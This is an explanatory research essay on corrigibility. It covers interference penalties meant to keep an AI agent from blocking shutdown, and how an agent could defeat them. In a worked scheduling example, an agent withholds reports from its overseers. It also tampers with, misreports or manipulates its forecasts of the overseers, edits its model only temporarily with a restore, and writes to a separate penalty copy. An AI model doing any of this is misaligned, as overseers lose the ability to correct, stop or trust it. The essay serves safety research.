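# Incentives for an AI to distort its own predictions of overseers' shutdown decisions

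## How an agent can come to measure its own interference with shutdown

The shutdown problem is how to build a useful AI system that people can turn off whenever they choose. It concerns agents, which are programs that choose one action after another in pursuit of a goal, such as fixing software or filling a staff rota. An agent can achieve most goals better if it keeps running, so one that plans far enough ahead has some reason to stop people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal.

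Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) stated the problem formally in *Corrigibility*, using a button that the programmers may or may not press. They wanted an agent that shuts down when the button is pressed, has no incentive to prevent or cause the press, builds other agents only if those also obey the button, and otherwise pursues its task. Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, reduces this to three requirements. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. Without the last requirement the problem would be easy, since a machine that never does anything meets the other two.

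Researchers still dispute how hard the shutdown problem is in practice. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the formal results don't support any prediction of catastrophe without further assumptions about what agents care about, and that some proposed solutions reduce performance too much. Researchers have also started to test for the problem routinely. *ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a way to insert shutdown requests into benchmarks that developers already use to evaluate agents.

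Support for a working off-switch is now mainstream. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a principle of interruptibility, under which operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point and the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. It advises developers to build the shutdown mechanism outside the agent's reasoning loop. This protects the mechanism but does less to protect the decision to use it, which is made by overseers, the people who decide whether the agent keeps running. Much of what they know about a busy agent comes from the agent itself, so it can leave the mechanism alone and still prevent them from seeing a reason to use it. Thornley lists several ways to do this, including hiding behaviour that people would dislike and dissuading them with misleading arguments.

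### Putting a number on interference

One response is to penalise or forbid interference with the overseers' decision. Either approach requires a number for how much a plan would interfere. That number has to come from a forecast, because the agent chooses its plan before anyone knows what the overseers will do.

Here, a plan is a course of action open to the agent, and the agent's predictive model forecasts what would follow from a plan. The overseer model is the part of the predictive model that forecasts what the overseers decide, both in situations the agent expects to meet and in hypothetical ones. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) contains about the simplest possible overseer model, in which a human switches a robot off exactly when the robot's proposed action would be bad for the human. The robot works out from this rule that it gains nothing by disabling its switch, because with a human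 that reliable, the switch blocks only bad actions. Real overseers don't follow such a simple rule, so a realistic overseer model would have to give probabilities.

Two of those probabilities matter. Write p(a) for the forecast chance that the overseers shut the agent down if it follows plan a. Write q for the baseline estimate, which is the agent's estimate of how likely the overseers would have been to shut it down had it not interfered. The interference of a plan is the shortfall between them:

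D(a) = max(0, q − p(a))

D is zero for a plan that leaves the chance of shutdown where it would have been, and 0.30 for a plan that cuts the chance from 40 percent to 10 percent.

Thornley uses the same two quantities. In that model, an agent can leave the button alone, in which case people press it with probability g, or try to prevent the pressing, which lowers the probability to f. Both probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. They are the right input for a theorem about what the agent will choose, but relying on them in a safeguard is more worrying, because D then measures interference only as accurately as the agent forecasts.

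The "max" in the formula means that only reductions count. Thornley's second requirement also rules out encouraging shutdown, and a designer who wanted to enforce that part too would use the absolute difference between q and p(a). Thorstad drops that part, reasoning that an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage a shutdown request.

An interference penalty can take either of two forms. In the weighted form the agent picks the plan with the highest score, where G(a) is the gain on the task and w is a fixed weight:

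score(a) = G(a) − w · D(a)

The form of the penalty comes from research on side effects. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) subtracts from an agent's task reward a weight times the world's deviation from a baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a strict rule because strict rules are inflexible. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible can't break eggs to make an omelette, but a penalized agent can still do so when the reward is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

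That flexibility is less desirable for shutdown, and the other form of the penalty, a lexical constraint, removes it. The agent must satisfy a lexical constraint first, however much it could gain on the task by violating it. It discards every plan whose D exceeds a tolerance t, then chooses the plan with the largest task gain from those that remain. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the shutdown instruction this sort of priority over anything else the system is helping its user do.

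### The scheduling agent

Suppose an agent draws up schedules overnight and normally sends its overseers a report before each schedule takes effect. Tonight's report would contain something they may not like. If they read it, there is a 0.40 chance they will shut the agent down, so an accurate baseline estimate is q = 0.40.

The agent has two plans. Plan A withholds the report and has a task gain of 12. The overseers would then know less and would shut the agent down with probability 0.10. Plan B sends the report and has a task gain of 5. The weight is 100 and the tolerance is 0.05.

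Without the penalty, the agent picks plan A, which scores 12 against plan B's 5. With the penalty, D(A) = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so A scores 12 − 30 = −18. Plan B is the conduct that the baseline describes, so D(B) = 0 and B still scores 5. The lexical constraint also rules out A, because 0.30 is six times the tolerance. The agent therefore picks B under either the penalty or the constraint, as the designers intended.

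If the agent's value of q were 0.12, with the overseers and the report unchanged, D(A) would be 0.02. Plan A would then score 12 − 2 = 10, beat plan B, and also meet the tolerance. The interference would be the same, because the overseers would still miss a report that had a 40 percent chance of making them stop the agent.

The agent can get the same result by distorting p(A) instead of q. If q stays at 0.40 and the agent sets p(A) at 0.38, predicting that the overseers would very probably find out anyway, D(A) is again 0.02. A safeguard that protected only the baseline estimate, q, would miss this distortion.

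| Forecasts in the overseer model | q | p(A) | D(A) | Score of A (B scores 5) | Is A within tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | −18 | No |
| Baseline estimate too low | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 10 | Yes |
| Forecast for plan A too high | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 10 | Yes |
| Both too low, by the same factor | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 3 | No |

Plan A gets through because of an error in the gap between the two forecasts. The last row shows that optimism about the overseers is not always enough to let it through. An agent that thinks its overseers are generally reluctant to shut it down will lower both forecasts together, and much of the error cancels. In this row, the agent underestimates every chance of shutdown by a factor of more than three and still sends the report.

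In the example, a lexical constraint stops a large task gain from justifying interference, but it protects against a wrong estimate hardly any better than the weighted penalty does. If the task gain of plan A rises from 12 to 40 and every forecast is accurate, the weighted score becomes 40 − 30 = 10, so the agent accepts the penalty and withholds the report. This is a version of Thornley's worry that an aversion to manipulating the button might hold up in training and then give way when an unusually attractive opportunity appears. The lexical constraint still bars plan A at a gain of 40, or of 4,000. But with the original gains and an accurate p(A), the weighted penalty fails once q falls below 0.17, and the lexical constraint fails once q falls to 0.15.

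### What counts as not interfering

The phrase "had it not interfered" is ambiguous. The natural reading is "had the agent done nothing", which the side-effects literature defines in a few ways. Krakovna and colleagues compare an inaction baseline, in which the agent never acts, with a stepwise baseline, in which the agent has acted as it did until now and skips only its latest action. In their toy example, a vase rides a conveyor belt towards its destruction and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. Under the inaction baseline the vase would have broken, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to match that outcome. The stepwise baseline removes this incentive.

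Both versions fail for the scheduling agent because an agent that does nothing sends no report. If inaction is the baseline, q is 0.10 and D(A) is zero, so withholding the report does not count as interference. Someone has to write down a baseline that describes the conduct the overseers are counting on, including sending the report.

Soares and colleagues point out that an action can lower the chance of a press without being manipulative. For example, an agent might take extra care to make sure a subagent is safe, which helps convince the programmers that all is well. Similarly, the scheduling agent might have a plan C that corrects the doubtful entry, reports the correction honestly, and lowers the chance of shutdown to 0.15. D(C) would be 0.25, so the rule would bar plan C along with plan A. A designer who wants to permit plan C has to let the baseline q depend on what there is to report.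 That seems right, but it also makes q depend more on judgement, and so easier to get wrong.

### Who supplies the estimate

Designers don't have to let the agent estimate its own interference. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) use a penalty of the same form with language-model agents and have outside evaluators score each candidate action against a cautious fallback. Other designs fix the estimate before the agent starts to plan. But the agent may still end up with the job, because someone has to forecast, for every plan under consideration, how particular people would react to events that haven't happened, and the agent already has a predictive model that does this.

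Several published proposals rely on the agent's own figures. The closest to an interference penalty is in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), which gives the agent five separate objectives, weighted so that the safety objectives dominate the task. One of them, "switch-access preservation", penalizes any change that an action makes to the agent's expectation that the off-switch works. This is narrower than D because it leaves out whether anyone will want to use the switch. It would not penalize the agent for withholding a report, though a separate objective rewards the agent for waiting for the human's decision. Nayebi proves that if the learned objectives are off by a small amount, the probability of a safety failure is at most a constant times the combined error in the objectives and the planning. This guarantee is useful if the agent's errors are small, but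 it gives no reason to expect that they will be, and Nayebi says the remaining difficulty is learning the objectives accurately.

Utility indifference, an earlier proposal by Stuart Armstrong, is a safeguard that also depends on a counterfactual estimate supplied by the agent. An agent that shuts down receives the reward it would have expected had it kept running, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) notes in passing that this expectation is the agent's "own estimation".

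### Why experience seldom corrects it

An agent can improve its ordinary forecasts by comparing them with what happens. The baseline estimate is harder to check because it is a probability for an event that may never take place. If the agent withholds its report one night, nobody learns what the overseers would have done after reading it. Even when it sends the report, it sees only one decision, and a single shutdown is compatible with a probability of either 0.40 or 0.12. Many routine reports would establish an average, but the nights that matter are those when the agent has something unusual to report.

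Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) faced the same obstacle in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They wanted to penalise recommender systems, the software that picks what people see in a feed, for shifting users' tastes, so they needed to know how those tastes would have drifted without the system's influence. They trained a model of users on past interactions and used it to predict behaviour under recommenders those users had never encountered, which required generalising to histories absent from the training data. The model did this almost as well as a method that knew the true dynamics. But they could make that comparison only because they simulated the users, with dynamics taken from an earlier published model of how preferences shift, whereas nobody knows the true dynamics of a group of overseers.

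Overman and Bayati use another kind of feedback. Their method raises the weight on the penalty whenever an action turns out to have caused a loss. This works for losses that somebody can see, such as a flaw in a piece of code. But if the loss is that the overseers would have stopped the agent and didn't get the chance, the method receives no feedback.

The scarcity of evidence also affects some errors more than others. If an agent's baseline estimate is too high, it sends the report, and the overseers' responses can bring the estimate down over many nights, but if the estimate is too low, the agent withholds the report and never receives the responses that would have shown the error. Errors that favour interference therefore tend to last longer than errors that discourage it, even when no part of the system has a motive for this.

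## The argument that an agent gains by changing its model of the overseers

Suppose the scheduling agent withholds tonight's report, and an engineer finds that the penalty calculation used a baseline estimate of 0.12 for the probability that the overseers would stop the agent. The true probability was 0.40. The engineer cannot tell from this error alone whether the agent had any incentive to distort the estimate. The error could have at least five different causes, which need different fixes.

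### Five ways to arrive at 0.12

The least worrying case is an honest error. The overseers have stopped the agent after about one in eight routine reports, and the agent has applied that rate to a report that is not routine. The penalty did not influence the forecast, and relevant evidence would correct the error.

In motivated prediction, the agent arrives at 0.12 because a low figure makes the penalty small enough for it to choose plan A. It has not altered any files, and it has no separate, more accurate estimate. It might, for instance, keep re-examining any forecast that makes the penalty large and accept the first one that makes it small.

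An agent tampers when it acts to replace a good estimate with a worse one. It can tamper with its beliefs by distorting its stored estimates, or the data behind them, in a useful direction, for example by deleting the log entries for nights when a report like this one led to a shutdown. It can also tamper with its model by changing the predictor itself, so that the same log yields 0.12 instead of 0.40.

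Misreporting does not change the agent's own estimate. If a separate program computes the penalty from a figure that the agent submits, the agent can keep its estimate of 0.40 and submit 0.12. An agent that had tampered with its model would submit 0.12 because that would be its actual estimate.

The agent can also change the overseers. Over several weeks it might teach them to treat doubtful entries as routine, until they really would stop it only 12 percent of the time. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, work through a similar case, in which an AI system decides first whether to manipulate its operator and then whether to shut down. The operator wants a shutdown half the time and, if not manipulated, asks for one exactly when they want it. After manipulation, the operator may fail to ask. An agent built on utility indifference, which compensates it for the reward it loses by shutting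 down, manipulates the operator and then obeys every request it receives. On average, the operator ends up worse off than if the agent had shut down.

An interference penalty applies to this conduct only if the baseline describes the overseers before the persuasion began. D is then 0.40 − 0.12 = 0.28, even on a night when the agent sends its report. If the agent instead recalculates q each night from the overseers as they are that night, D is zero.

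The table shows what each history does to the chance of shutdown if the agent sends the report.

| What happened | Agent's own forecast | Figure in the penalty | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Motivated prediction | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Belief or model tampering | 0.12, formerly 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Misreporting | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Changing the overseers | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12, formerly 0.40 |

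### A test for motive

Comparing an agent's forecast with the truth cannot show whether an error is honest or motivated, because both kinds of error can produce the same forecast. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the forecast would differ if the penalty weight were zero.

To apply the test, the engineer runs the agent twice on the same log, once with w = 100 and once with w = 0. If the forecast of 0.12 is an honest error, it stays the same in both runs, because the routine reports mislead the agent regardless of how it uses the forecast. A motivated forecast moves from 0.12 back towards 0.40 when w = 0. A lexical constraint has no weight to set to zero, but raising the tolerance to 1 has the same effect because it lifts the ban.

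Both runs have to use the same log because the weight also affects what the agent does. An agent with no penalty withholds its reports from the first night, so its forecast may differ only because it has learned less. But a fixed log also hides belief tampering, because any altered records are already in it. To detect tampering, the engineer has to start both runs before the agent could alter anything and compare what the agent does to its records in each run. To detect misreporting, the engineer has to test the forecast the agent submits, because the forecast it holds stays at 0.40 throughout.

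A forecast can pass the test and still be distorted. A bonus for reassuring forecasts would skew both runs equally, so comparing them would not reveal it. And if training has already built a skew into the predictor, setting the weight to zero won't remove it.

### The argument and its arithmetic

Of the five, tampering has the most explicit argument behind it. The argument has four premises:

1. Some plan that lowers the chance of shutdown brings a larger task gain than any plan that leaves it alone.
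2. The penalty on that plan depends on q.
3. The agent can affect the model that produces q.
4. The agent scores each step of a plan with whatever overseer model will be in place when the penalty falls due.

If all four hold, the agent can raise the score of the interfering plan by changing the model first.

An agent can meet the first premise by preferring not to be shut down, for instance because a shutdown would prevent it from doing tomorrow's work. An agent with no preference about shutdown can also meet the premise. For example, writing the report might take an hour of computing time that the agent could spend on the schedule. Plan A would then do better on the task, and the lower chance of shutdown would be a by-product.

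Let c be the cost of editing the model, in the same units as the task gain, and suppose the edit moves q from 0.40 to 0.12. Then

score(edit, then A) = 12 − c − 100 × (0.12 − 0.10) = 10 − c

Plan B still scores 5, so the agent edits the model and withholds the report whenever c is less than 5. A more thorough edit would set q to 0.10, which would make D zero. Withholding the report would then score 12 − c, so the agent would do it whenever c is less than 7. Increasing the penalty weight would not deter the thorough edit, because the penalty is zero at any weight when D is zero.

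A lexical constraint does no better. Even the rougher edit brings plan A within the tolerance, so the agent compares 12 − c with 5 and again makes the edit if doing so loses it fewer than 7 points. If the task gain of plan A rises to 40, the weighted penalty no longer deters the agent from plan A, so the rougher edit is worth at most the 28 points of penalty that it saves. The lexical constraint still rules out plan A unless the agent makes the edit, so the agent would give up as many as 35 points to make it, and that amount grows with the task gain.

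The agent need not be confused at any point. While choosing, it forecasts 0.40 and foresees that the penalty calculation will use 0.12 after the edit. The edit helps only because of the fourth premise. If the agent scored the whole plan with the model it has while choosing, "edit, then A" would come to 12 − c − 30, which is worse than plan A with no edit.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) reached a similar conclusion for agents that can rewrite their own policy or utility function, the rule that assigns a value to outcomes. It found that this ability is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of rewriting itself and judges the future by its current utility function. In its example of what can otherwise go wrong, a chess program that submits its moves as text finds a bug that lets it submit a command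 that makes its utility function assign 1 to every outcome. After that, the program only has to stop anyone from undoing the change.

The theorem assumes that the agent cannot rewrite its beliefs, so it does not directly cover an edit to an overseer model. The resemblance is still close, because once a penalty depends on an overseer model, that model is used both to predict what the overseers will do and to help decide which plans count as good. An agent that edits the model to change which plans count as good is doing what the chess program did.

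### What a causal diagram can establish

The arithmetic depends on numbers that a designer will rarely have. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) presents a test that needs only the causal structure. The test uses a causal influence diagram, in which one node stands for the agent's decision, one or more for its utility, and others for variables in between. Arrows run from causes to effects.

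They then define an instrumental control incentive, which is roughly a reason to use some variable X as a tool. Let X take the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything else stays as the agent's best decision leaves it. The agent has the incentive if this can change its expected utility, and if the same is true for every optimal way of choosing. They prove that a diagram with a single decision admits such an incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to utility. For the scheduling agent, the path is:

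action → overseer model → q → penalty → score

A diagram with such a path admits the incentive, meaning that some choice of numbers produces it, but the numbers in the actual system may not. For example, with w = 0 or an editing cost of 9, the scheduling agent does not gain by making the edit, though the diagram is unchanged. If there is no such path, no choice of numbers can produce the incentive, so the absence of a path proves the system safe in this one respect. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) states the general rule that a diagram can establish the absence of an instrumental goal but not its presence.

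The criterion also does not measure how strong an incentive is, and it requires the designer who draws the diagram to know the true causal relationships, which is difficult for an overseer model. If the agent can write to a notes file that the predictor later reads, and the designer leaves that influence out of the diagram, the proof does not apply to the system in use.

Side effects do not count as incentives under this definition. Each report the agent sends adds to its log and so changes q slightly, but that alone does not make q a tool. The zero-weight test makes much the same distinction.

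A further rule from the reward-tampering paper explains why the overseer model is more exposed to corruption than the agent's other forecasts. If every path from a variable to utility passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative. This is true of most forecasts. For example, a forecast of tomorrow's staff absences affects the score only through the schedule the agent builds on it, so the agent gains by making the forecast accurate. It was also true of the overseer model before the designers added the interference penalty. The penalty adds an arrow from q to the score that bypasses the agent's actions, which gives the agent a reason to corrupt the model.

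*Agent Incentives* describes a case where replacing people with a model of them removes a bad incentive. A recommender system rewarded for clicks may gain by changing its users' opinions, because those opinions affect what they click. This incentive disappears if the system is instead rewarded for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the users' original tastes. The remedy works because the recommender's decision cannot affect the separate model (the diagram has no arrow from one to the other), but an agent that maintains its own overseer model can affect that model through its decisions.

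### The delusion box and reward tampering

The idea that an agent might prefer to corrupt its own information predates interference penalties. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The agent chooses the program that transforms each observation, and at the start this program leaves every observation unchanged.

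Ring and Orseau asked which of four idealised learning agents would use the box. An agent that maximises reward would, because the reward arrives as part of the observation and the agent can set it permanently to the maximum of 1. They calculated that this agent would start using the box, at the latest, once its confidence that it has one exceeds 1/(2 − r), where r is the average reward it expects from honest work. For an agent that earns half the maximum reward honestly, the threshold is two-thirds. An agent whose goal is defined by its observations would also use the box, to feed itself the observations that count as success.

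The other two agents are more relevant to forecasting. One earns utility for each correct prediction of its next observation, and it too would use the box, to replace its observations of the world with a sequence that is easy to predict. Rewarding an agent for accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that it will keep an accurate model of anything outside itself. Only the agent that seeks knowledge would avoid constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from a sequence that it wrote.

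Reward tampering is the later and more general name for this family of problems. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two versions in their reward-tampering paper. Claim 1 is that a standard reinforcement-learning agent, which learns to maximise the reward it observes, may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the program that computes the reward. Their example is a small simulated board where the designers want the agent to move diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. The agent can step on certain tiles to switch whether each kind of object earns +1 or −1, and its best policy is to set both to +1 and collect everything. Claim 6 is that the agent may also have an instrumental goal to tamper with the program's inputs. In the example for this claim, the agent adds fake diamonds to its own field of view and then walks to the goal area.

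Editing the predictor that yields q corresponds to the first claim, because it changes the mechanism. Deleting log entries corresponds to the second, because it leaves the mechanism intact but gives it false data. Both claims include the word "may" because the diagrams can't establish anything stronger. Everitt and colleagues note one exception to Claim 1, since an agent has no reason to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum everywhere. Likewise, the scheduling agent has no penalty to escape if D is already zero for every plan it might want.

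*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that, under mild assumptions, tampering is the best policy for an agent that maximises long-run reward, if the agent is able to do it. The paper compares such an agent to a bear cub that does tricks for fish until it is strong enough to take the fish from the trainer. But it adds that an agent that had never tampered during training would need a high level of understanding of computing and machine learning to anticipate that tampering would work.

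The scheduling agent may have less to work out than the agent in their account, because it supplies the estimate itself and doesn't have to discover the memory location that holds its reward. The results would also be less conspicuous. An agent that has seized its own reward signal has little reason to keep working, and somebody would probably notice, whereas the scheduling agent with an edited q keeps producing good schedules and occasionally fails to send a report.

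### Would the agent mind being shut down?

Thorstad objects that Thornley's theorem covers only unprompted preferences, those an agent has before anyone asks it to do something. This objection bears on the first premise. His example is a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it if left alone, but once told to drop it, the dog would rather comply. Thorstad adds an earlier stage to the model, at which people can ask the agent to shut down, and argues that the request changes the problem in two ways.

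A shutdown request changes what the agent should believe. People who ask an agent to stop have probably seen something wrong, so the agent should think it more likely that continuing would be catastrophic, and many agents would then prefer to be shut down. The request also changes the agent's options, because it must now either comply or defy the request, and an agent that cares about human preferences will not be indifferent between the two. Thorstad says that anyone who rejects this must defend the assumption that agents will be badly confused about human preferences or largely unconcerned with them, even when people state them emphatically.

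For the scheduling agent, the objection implies that a 40 percent chance of a shutdown request is a reason to send the report. If a request would reveal that the schedule is harmful, withholding the report deprives the agent of a useful check, so plan A is worth less than 12. The agent would then choose plan B even without a penalty and would gain nothing by editing q.

This depends on how much the agent thinks it would learn from a request, which q alone does not determine. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the schedule would do harm. If the overseers would stop every harmful schedule and one in seven harmless ones, they would stop this one with probability 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40, and a request would raise the agent's estimate of the chance of harm to 0.30/0.40, or 75 percent. But if they would stop any schedule 40 percent of the time, harmful or not, q is again 0.40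 and a request leaves the estimate at 30 percent. An agent that believes its overseers behave in this second way has no reason to want their opinion. Thorstad's argument therefore works only if the agent's overseer model is right about why the overseers make requests, as well as how often.

Carey and Everitt give reasons to doubt that this will always be so. They discuss cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Thorstad cites as teaching the lesson he wants. In this approach, an agent tries to serve a person whose preferences it has to infer. They point out that such an agent may ignore instructions if the person is not fully rational or if the agent starts with inaccurate beliefs. In one of their examples, manipulation scrambles one kind of operator's answers but not another's. The agent manipulates the operator and then decodes the answer by assuming the operator is the kind it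 thinks more likely, and no single policy does well with both kinds.

Thorstad's agent updates on a request that somebody has already made, whereas the scheduling agent acts earlier, to make sure that the request never comes. It would have to value the information in advance, which it will do only if it has real doubts about its own plan. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) distinguishes agents by whether they have such doubts. For an agent that treats its goal as settled and trusts its own competence in pursuing it, human power to override it is only a disadvantage, whatever the goal. An agent that is uncertain about its objective does better to defer to people, provided that the agent is well calibrated and the people are reasonably rational. Clark concedes that researchers dispute how common settled agents are, and that nobody has tested whether agents trust their own competence in this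 way.

Clark also distinguishes removing the overseers from managing them. A correctly specified goal that includes human welfare rules out destroying people, but it does not rule out making them less likely ever to use their override, since that need not harm anybody. This limits how far Thorstad's reassurance applies. He argues against the claim that agents will cause an existential catastrophe after people have emphatically told them to stop, and he grants that agents will not always do what people want. The first premise requires only a smaller failing, which is that the agent has at least one plan on which it does better at its task by keeping people uninformed.

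The objection is right only in that the argument doesn't apply to every agent. An agent that sees its overseers as a source of correction has no motive to distort its model of them, so the penalty is redundant for it. But designers who add a penalty presumably aren't confident that they have built such an agent.

### What a false model costs the agent

An agent that edits its model of the overseers still has to use that model to predict which schedules they will approve and to decide when to consult them. If the model understates their readiness to intervene, the agent will make bad decisions. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* uses the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer to make the general point that agents with inaccurate models will fail in ways much simpler than wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward.

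This is part of c in the arithmetic, and it can determine whether the edit is worth making. Suppose making the edit lowers the agent's score by 1, and rejected schedules and wasted work then lower it by 0.8 every night. The edit gains the agent 5 on a night with a damaging report, because plan A then scores 10 where plan B scores 5, and nothing on other nights. If damaging reports turn up one night in ten, the edit gains an average of 0.5 a night and loses 0.8. A lasting edit would therefore leave the agent worse off, and a capable agent would not make it.

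But if the edit lasts only one night, the agent loses 1.8 in total and scores 8.2, still well ahead of plan B. Before making the edit, it would have to save a copy of the old model and arrange for that copy to be restored, because afterward it would believe the new figure and see nothing to repair. It could also limit the edit to the kind of report in question, so that the model stays accurate about everything else. Both approaches require finer control over the agent's own workings than a crude edit does, so the objection is stronger against agents that lack that control.

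The agent loses even less by distorting its model of the overseers if its planning and the penalty use separate sources of information. In the reward-tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent has some reason to leave its observations alone when the reward program uses the same ones, because it may need the information itself. It lacks that reason if the two use different observations. Ring and Orseau found the same contrast among their agents. The reward-maximiser can fix its reward at 1 and still observe the rest of the world, but the goal-seeker and the predictor have to overwrite their observations, so they lose information about the world.

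A developer might well give the penalty calculation its own copy of the overseer model, if only to keep the software organized. If the agent can write to that copy, it can lower q there while still planning with the accurate original. It then loses no more by editing the copy than it would by misreporting.

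## Judging plans by the current model instead of the future one

The scheduling agent gains by editing its overseer model only because it scores each step of a plan with whatever model will be in place when the penalty falls due. A designer can change that rule. Let k be the moment when the agent chooses its plan and let t stand for each later step. M_k and M_t are the overseer models the agent has at those times, G_t is the task gain at step t, and D_t(M) is the interference at step t according to model M. The agent can then maximise either of two totals:

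future-model evaluation: sum over t of [ G_t − w · D_t(M_t) ]

current-model evaluation: sum over t of [ G_t − w · D_t(M_k) ]

Future-model evaluation calculates the penalty with M_t, and current-model evaluation differs only in using M_k. The agent can change M_t before the penalty is calculated, but it has no such opportunity with M_k because M_k already exists when the agent starts to choose.

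The table reruns the example with q = 0.40, p(A) = 0.10 and an editing cost of c.

| Plan | Future-model evaluation | Current-model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| B: send the report | 5 | 5 |
| A: withhold the report | −18 | −18 |
| Edit q to 0.12, then A | 10 − c | −18 − c |
| Edit q to 0.10, then A | 12 − c | −18 − c |

In the right-hand column, the agent gains nothing from an edit and always loses c, so it no longer has a motive to edit. The same is true under a lexical constraint, because M_k's estimate of plan A's interference is 0.30 with or without the edit.

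Even with its overseer model intact, the agent still withholds the report if the task gain outweighs the weighted penalty.

### Where the idea comes from

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It makes a change only after proving that the change yields higher utility than leaving the code alone. The proof has to use the definition of utility already in the code, so the program cannot justify a new definition by the high scores it would get under that definition. A scheduling agent built this way would have to prove that, under the unedited penalty, "edit, then A" beats sending the report, which is false. The drawback is that the program must also pass up every real improvement that it cannot prove.

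Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) describes agents that learn what their goals should be. Such an agent has several candidate utility functions and a rule for updating their probabilities as evidence comes in. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post that explains the design, the agent evaluates each possible future using the probabilities the candidates would have if that future came about. The agent thus uses its future estimates, but it calculates them with its current learning rule.

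In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposed a remedy for the delusion box, a device that lets an agent overwrite its own observations. Hibbard's agent computes utility from its learned model of the world instead of directly from its observations. In one example, three hidden true-or-false variables follow a nearly fixed cycle. The agent can observe two of them and earns 1 whenever it correctly guesses the third. It can also feed itself invented observations. Under its current model, it expects to guess right 99 percent of the time if it keeps observing the variables and 50 percent of the time if it does not, so it leaves its observations unaltered.

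Hibbard showed this in two small examples but did not prove it for a general class of agents. The argument also requires some randomness in the world, because an agent that has fully learned a predictable cycle no longer needs to watch it. Hibbard gives a human parallel in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). A person looking at a syringe of an addictive drug can foresee becoming an addict who neglects family, friends and work, and refuses the drug because they judge that future by what they care about now.

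A utility function computed from a model still has to refer to the right part of the model. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a counterexample in which utility depends on the reward signal after any distortion, so utility is highest when the agent has fixed that signal at its maximum. The paper also reports Hibbard's reply that his own proposal is different in spirit. An interference penalty would have the same fault if its designers based it on the figure stored in the penalty file instead of the chance that the overseers stop the agent.

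In their self-modification paper, Everitt and colleagues compared three ways for an agent to score its future:

- A "hedonistic" agent, like the chess program that rewrote its own utility function, scores each step with the utility function it will have by then.
- A "realistic" agent scores every step with its present utility function and correctly predicts how a modified version of itself would act. Whatever changes it makes to itself, it goes on acting optimally by its original function. It can still accept harmless changes, such as a rewrite that makes it faster.
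- An "ignorant" agent also uses its present utility function, but plans as if modifying itself would not affect its later choices. It is indifferent to such changes and may damage itself by accident.

Future-model evaluation is the hedonistic rule applied to the overseer model, and the other two agents correspond to two versions of current-model evaluation.

### Time-inconsistency and the two ways to handle it

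Under current-model evaluation, the agent scores plans with whichever model it has at the time. If the model changes partway through a plan, the agent may abandon the plan or undo its own work. This time-inconsistency arises because the agent now chooses by a different standard from the one it used when it made the plan.

Everitt and colleagues explore this approach in their reward-tampering paper with a rocks-and-diamonds board, on which the agent can step on tiles to flip the reward settings. The designers want diamonds, but the settings start with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. If the agent steps on a tile that represents the user, the user corrects both settings. This tile is directly below the agent's starting square, and there is a wall to the right, so the agent has to make a detour to avoid the user.

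An agent that uses current-model evaluation judges every later step by its current settings, so it gains nothing by flipping them. How it acts toward the user depends on how it treats its own later choices.

A time-inconsistency-considering (TI-considering) agent takes into account that later versions of itself may choose differently. It works backwards from the last step, finding what each later version would choose under the settings in force by then, and scores the result by its current settings. It predicts that if it steps on the user's tile, it will go on to collect diamonds, which its current settings penalize. It therefore walks around the user, leaves the settings unchanged and collects rocks.

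A TI-ignoring agent plans as if its present settings would govern all its later choices. It therefore expects stepping on the user's tile to make no difference, and takes the direct route across it. The user then corrects the settings, and the agent plans again with the corrected ones and gathers diamonds, as the designers intended. But if the tile were in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would collect rocks.

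Designers may build a TI-considering or TI-ignoring agent without deciding to, through their choice of learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses of two standard algorithms. Some variants of SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next, may be naturally TI-considering. Q-learning, which learns from the best action available at the next step whether or not the agent takes it, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

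*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses a method similar to TI-ignoring planning. The agent finds the best action in a deliberately unrealistic model of the world, then performs that action in the real one. One of Holtman's agents has an input terminal through which people can keep improving its reward function, and the design suppresses the agent's incentive to manipulate those improvements.

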